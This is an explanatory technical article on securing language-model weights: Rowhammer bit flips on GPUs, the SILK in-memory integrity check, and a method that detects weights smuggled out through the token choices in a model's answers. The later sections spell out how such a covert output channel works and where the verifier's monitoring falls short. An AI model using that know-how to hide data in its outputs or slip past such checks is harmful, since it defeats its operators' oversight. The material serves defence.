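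With error correction on, the A6000 had an error about once an hour that it could detect but not repair, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. GPUThor reports 94 of these errors and one silent error that could be exploited. An attacker is therefore much more likely to crash a model than to change it unnoticed.

An operator could detect a silent error in the weights by recording a digest of the weights in GPU memory right after loading and checking them against it every hour. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore overstates the problem when it describes the result of a silent error as "a wrong weight nobody will find". The wrong weight could still affect up to an hour of answers before the operator found it.

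The GPUThor attack flipped no bits on the HBM cards that the researchers tested. Large data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use HBM, so the biggest models are probably safe from the attack in its present form. But quantising the example model to four bits per weight shrinks it to 35 gigabytes, which would fit on one 48-gigabyte A6000. Four-bit whole numbers have no exponent, so a flip can move a weight by at most half its range. Their scaling factors are usually floating-point numbers, and a flip in one of those could do much more damage.

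The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU, so giving each customer a whole GPU, as NVIDIA's confidential mode requires, prevents one customer from damaging another's weights this way. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, passed NVIDIA's guidance on to its members. The guidance recommends reviewing how users share GPUs, keeping error correction on, restricting the GPU's access to the host's memory, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. Counting repaired errors is also of limited use for monitoring, because the A6000's count largely stops rising after a few thousand.

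### Checking weights as the chip reads them

Error correction follows a public rule and can fail when three bits flip. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that depends on a secret key and runs every time the chip reads weights from external memory. It assumes that the chip can be trusted and that an attacker can change anything outside it.

The usual approach stores a separate tag for each block of weights. Small blocks require fetching many tags, while large blocks make the chip wait for a whole block before using any of it. SILK instead hides most of the checks inside the weights.

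This is possible because quantisation leaves some freedom. In a four-bit model each weight has one of 16 levels, and changing its lowest bit moves it by one level. The quantising software can store a weight of 4.49 levels as either 4 or 5 with almost the same error. SILK takes 512 weights at a time, which fill 256 bytes, and chooses their lowest bits so that

Hz = c (mod 2)

Here z is the list of 512 lowest bits, H is a secret 36-row table of zeros and ones, and c is a 36-bit check that the chip computes with its key. Each row of H picks out some of the bits in z, and the matching bit of c determines whether the number of ones among them must be even or odd. About 2^476 of the 2^512 settings meet all 36 conditions, so the software can choose one that does little harm. It then compensates for the error by adjusting the weights it has yet to quantise.

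A check stored in the weights has to depend on them, but storing it changes them. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each block's check from that block's upper bits and the previous block's lowest bits. If an attacker changes a block's lowest bits and happens to pass that block's check, the change will still affect the next block's check. Each group of 32 blocks takes up 8,192 bytes and is covered by a 16-byte tag, so the tags add about 0.2% to storage.

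The chip starts computing with most blocks once the block and the one after it have passed, but it releases no results until the group's tag also matches. It locks the key after 64 failures. An attacker's chance of getting altered weights into the computation is therefore about

65 / 2³⁶ ≈ 1 in a billion

and the tag would almost certainly stop the results from leaving the chip.

The hidden checks barely affect the model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average for each of the four-bit models tested, which had up to 14 billion weights. Keeping the effect this small requires choosing the bits carefully. On the small model TinyLlama, writing checks into fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%, compared with 0.07% for SILK.

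Reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41% longer with SILK than with no protection. A comparison method with a separate tag for every 256 bytes added 1.95%. The same method with 512-byte blocks added only 1.19%, which makes SILK's advantage smaller. SILK's checking circuit was about 28% larger than the comparison circuit.

Nobody has reported building a SILK chip. Qi and colleagues wrote a detailed circuit design, simulated it, and confirmed that it matched a reference program bit for bit. They estimated its size with a research model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process and its energy use from published figures. In simulation, altered weights never produced any output. The one-in-a-billion figure is calculated, because an attack on 36-bit checks would almost never succeed in a test. The researchers instead attacked four- to eight-bit checks, and the success rates agreed with the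 theory.

The speeds suit small devices. At the design's 600 MHz clock rate, four bytes per cycle is 2.4 gigabytes a second, so the four-bit version of the example model would need about 15 seconds per token. A data-centre GPU reads memory roughly a thousand times faster, so it would need many such circuits in parallel.

SILK also complicates distribution because its security analysis assumes a separate key for each device, and different keys produce different lowest bits in the weights. A developer with 1,000 devices would have 1,000 slightly different files, each with its own digest to sign. An attacker who can cause bit flips could still stop the model by triggering 64 failures. SILK also does not keep the weights secret.

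### Who can read the loaded weights?

On an ordinary server, the administrator and the operator of the hypervisor can copy the decrypted weights. Every library and plug-in inside the model server has the same access as the server itself, so a malicious update to any one of them can copy the weights too. Someone who obtains a crash report or a swap file may also find weights in it, because the operating system creates these files by copying memory to disk.

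Bit flips can give another customer's program on the same GPU unauthorized access to the weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes flips in the GPU's page tables, the records of which program may use which memory. After such a flip, a program with no special rights could read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The attack assumed that error correction was off, which was the default for the A6000 and A4000 machines at two cloud providers. GPUThor later achieved the same with error correction on.

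Confidential virtual machines don't protect the weights from an intruder who takes over the model server inside, because the weights are readable there. Strict network rules can stop that intruder from sending out a large file, but the server still has to send answers, and the intruder could use those to leak the weights in small pieces.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

An intruder could hide weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing between two natural words to signal a 0 or a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes an output check to detect this. It assumes that the intruder fully controls the server running the model and that an accomplice outside can send it any prompts. The defender has a separate verification server and a log of every prompt and answer that the intruder can't alter, and secretly chooses at random which answers to check.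 The method doesn't cover side channels or physical theft.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to pick one. Suppose that after "The train was" the model gives "late" 60%, "full" 30% and "empty" 10%, and the random number is 0.35. Because 0.35 falls within the first 60%, the server should output "late". The random number comes from a seed in the log, so the verification server can repeat the choice with a trusted copy of the model. If the intruder's server output "full" to signal a 1, the verification server will detect the mismatch.

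Honest servers also produce occasional mismatches, because a GPU's rounding errors depend on the order in which it adds numbers. If the random number were 0.5999, a tiny rounding difference could lead an honest server to choose "full". So the verifier estimates how likely each token was, given normal rounding errors, and flags the unlikely ones. In the experiments, rounding errors could plausibly have changed only about 2% of tokens, and a thief can hide data undetected only in those tokens.

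If the verifier would accept n different tokens at some position, the thief's choice among them carries at most log₂ n bits. That limit is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and about 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the output could otherwise carry. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of output a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

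The same limit of five gigabytes a day protects smaller models less. A thief could copy the example model out in 28 days. One willing to accept a four-bit version could quantise the model on the server first and copy it out in a week.

Checking takes little compute because the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. A terabyte a day is about 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If 1% of them contained hidden data, a random check of 0.02% of all messages would include about 1,000 messages with hidden data.

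False alarms could be a bigger problem. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, a legitimate 500-token answer would contain five false flags on average at 1%. At 0.01%, only about one such answer in 20 would contain any. A thief might also find prompts that produce more close calls than the ordinary conversations in the tests. An intruder skilled enough to take over the main server may try the verification server next, so the paper suggests isolating that server, if necessary from almost all network connections.

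The comparison can also reveal altered weights, since a badly damaged model gives different answers from the trusted copy. It is less likely to catch a backdoor, because the verifier would have to sample one of the few messages that trigger it.

All of this works only if someone other than the thief controls the log and the outgoing traffic. A developer that runs its own service can arrange that, but a customer running the model in its own building could leave messages out of the log.
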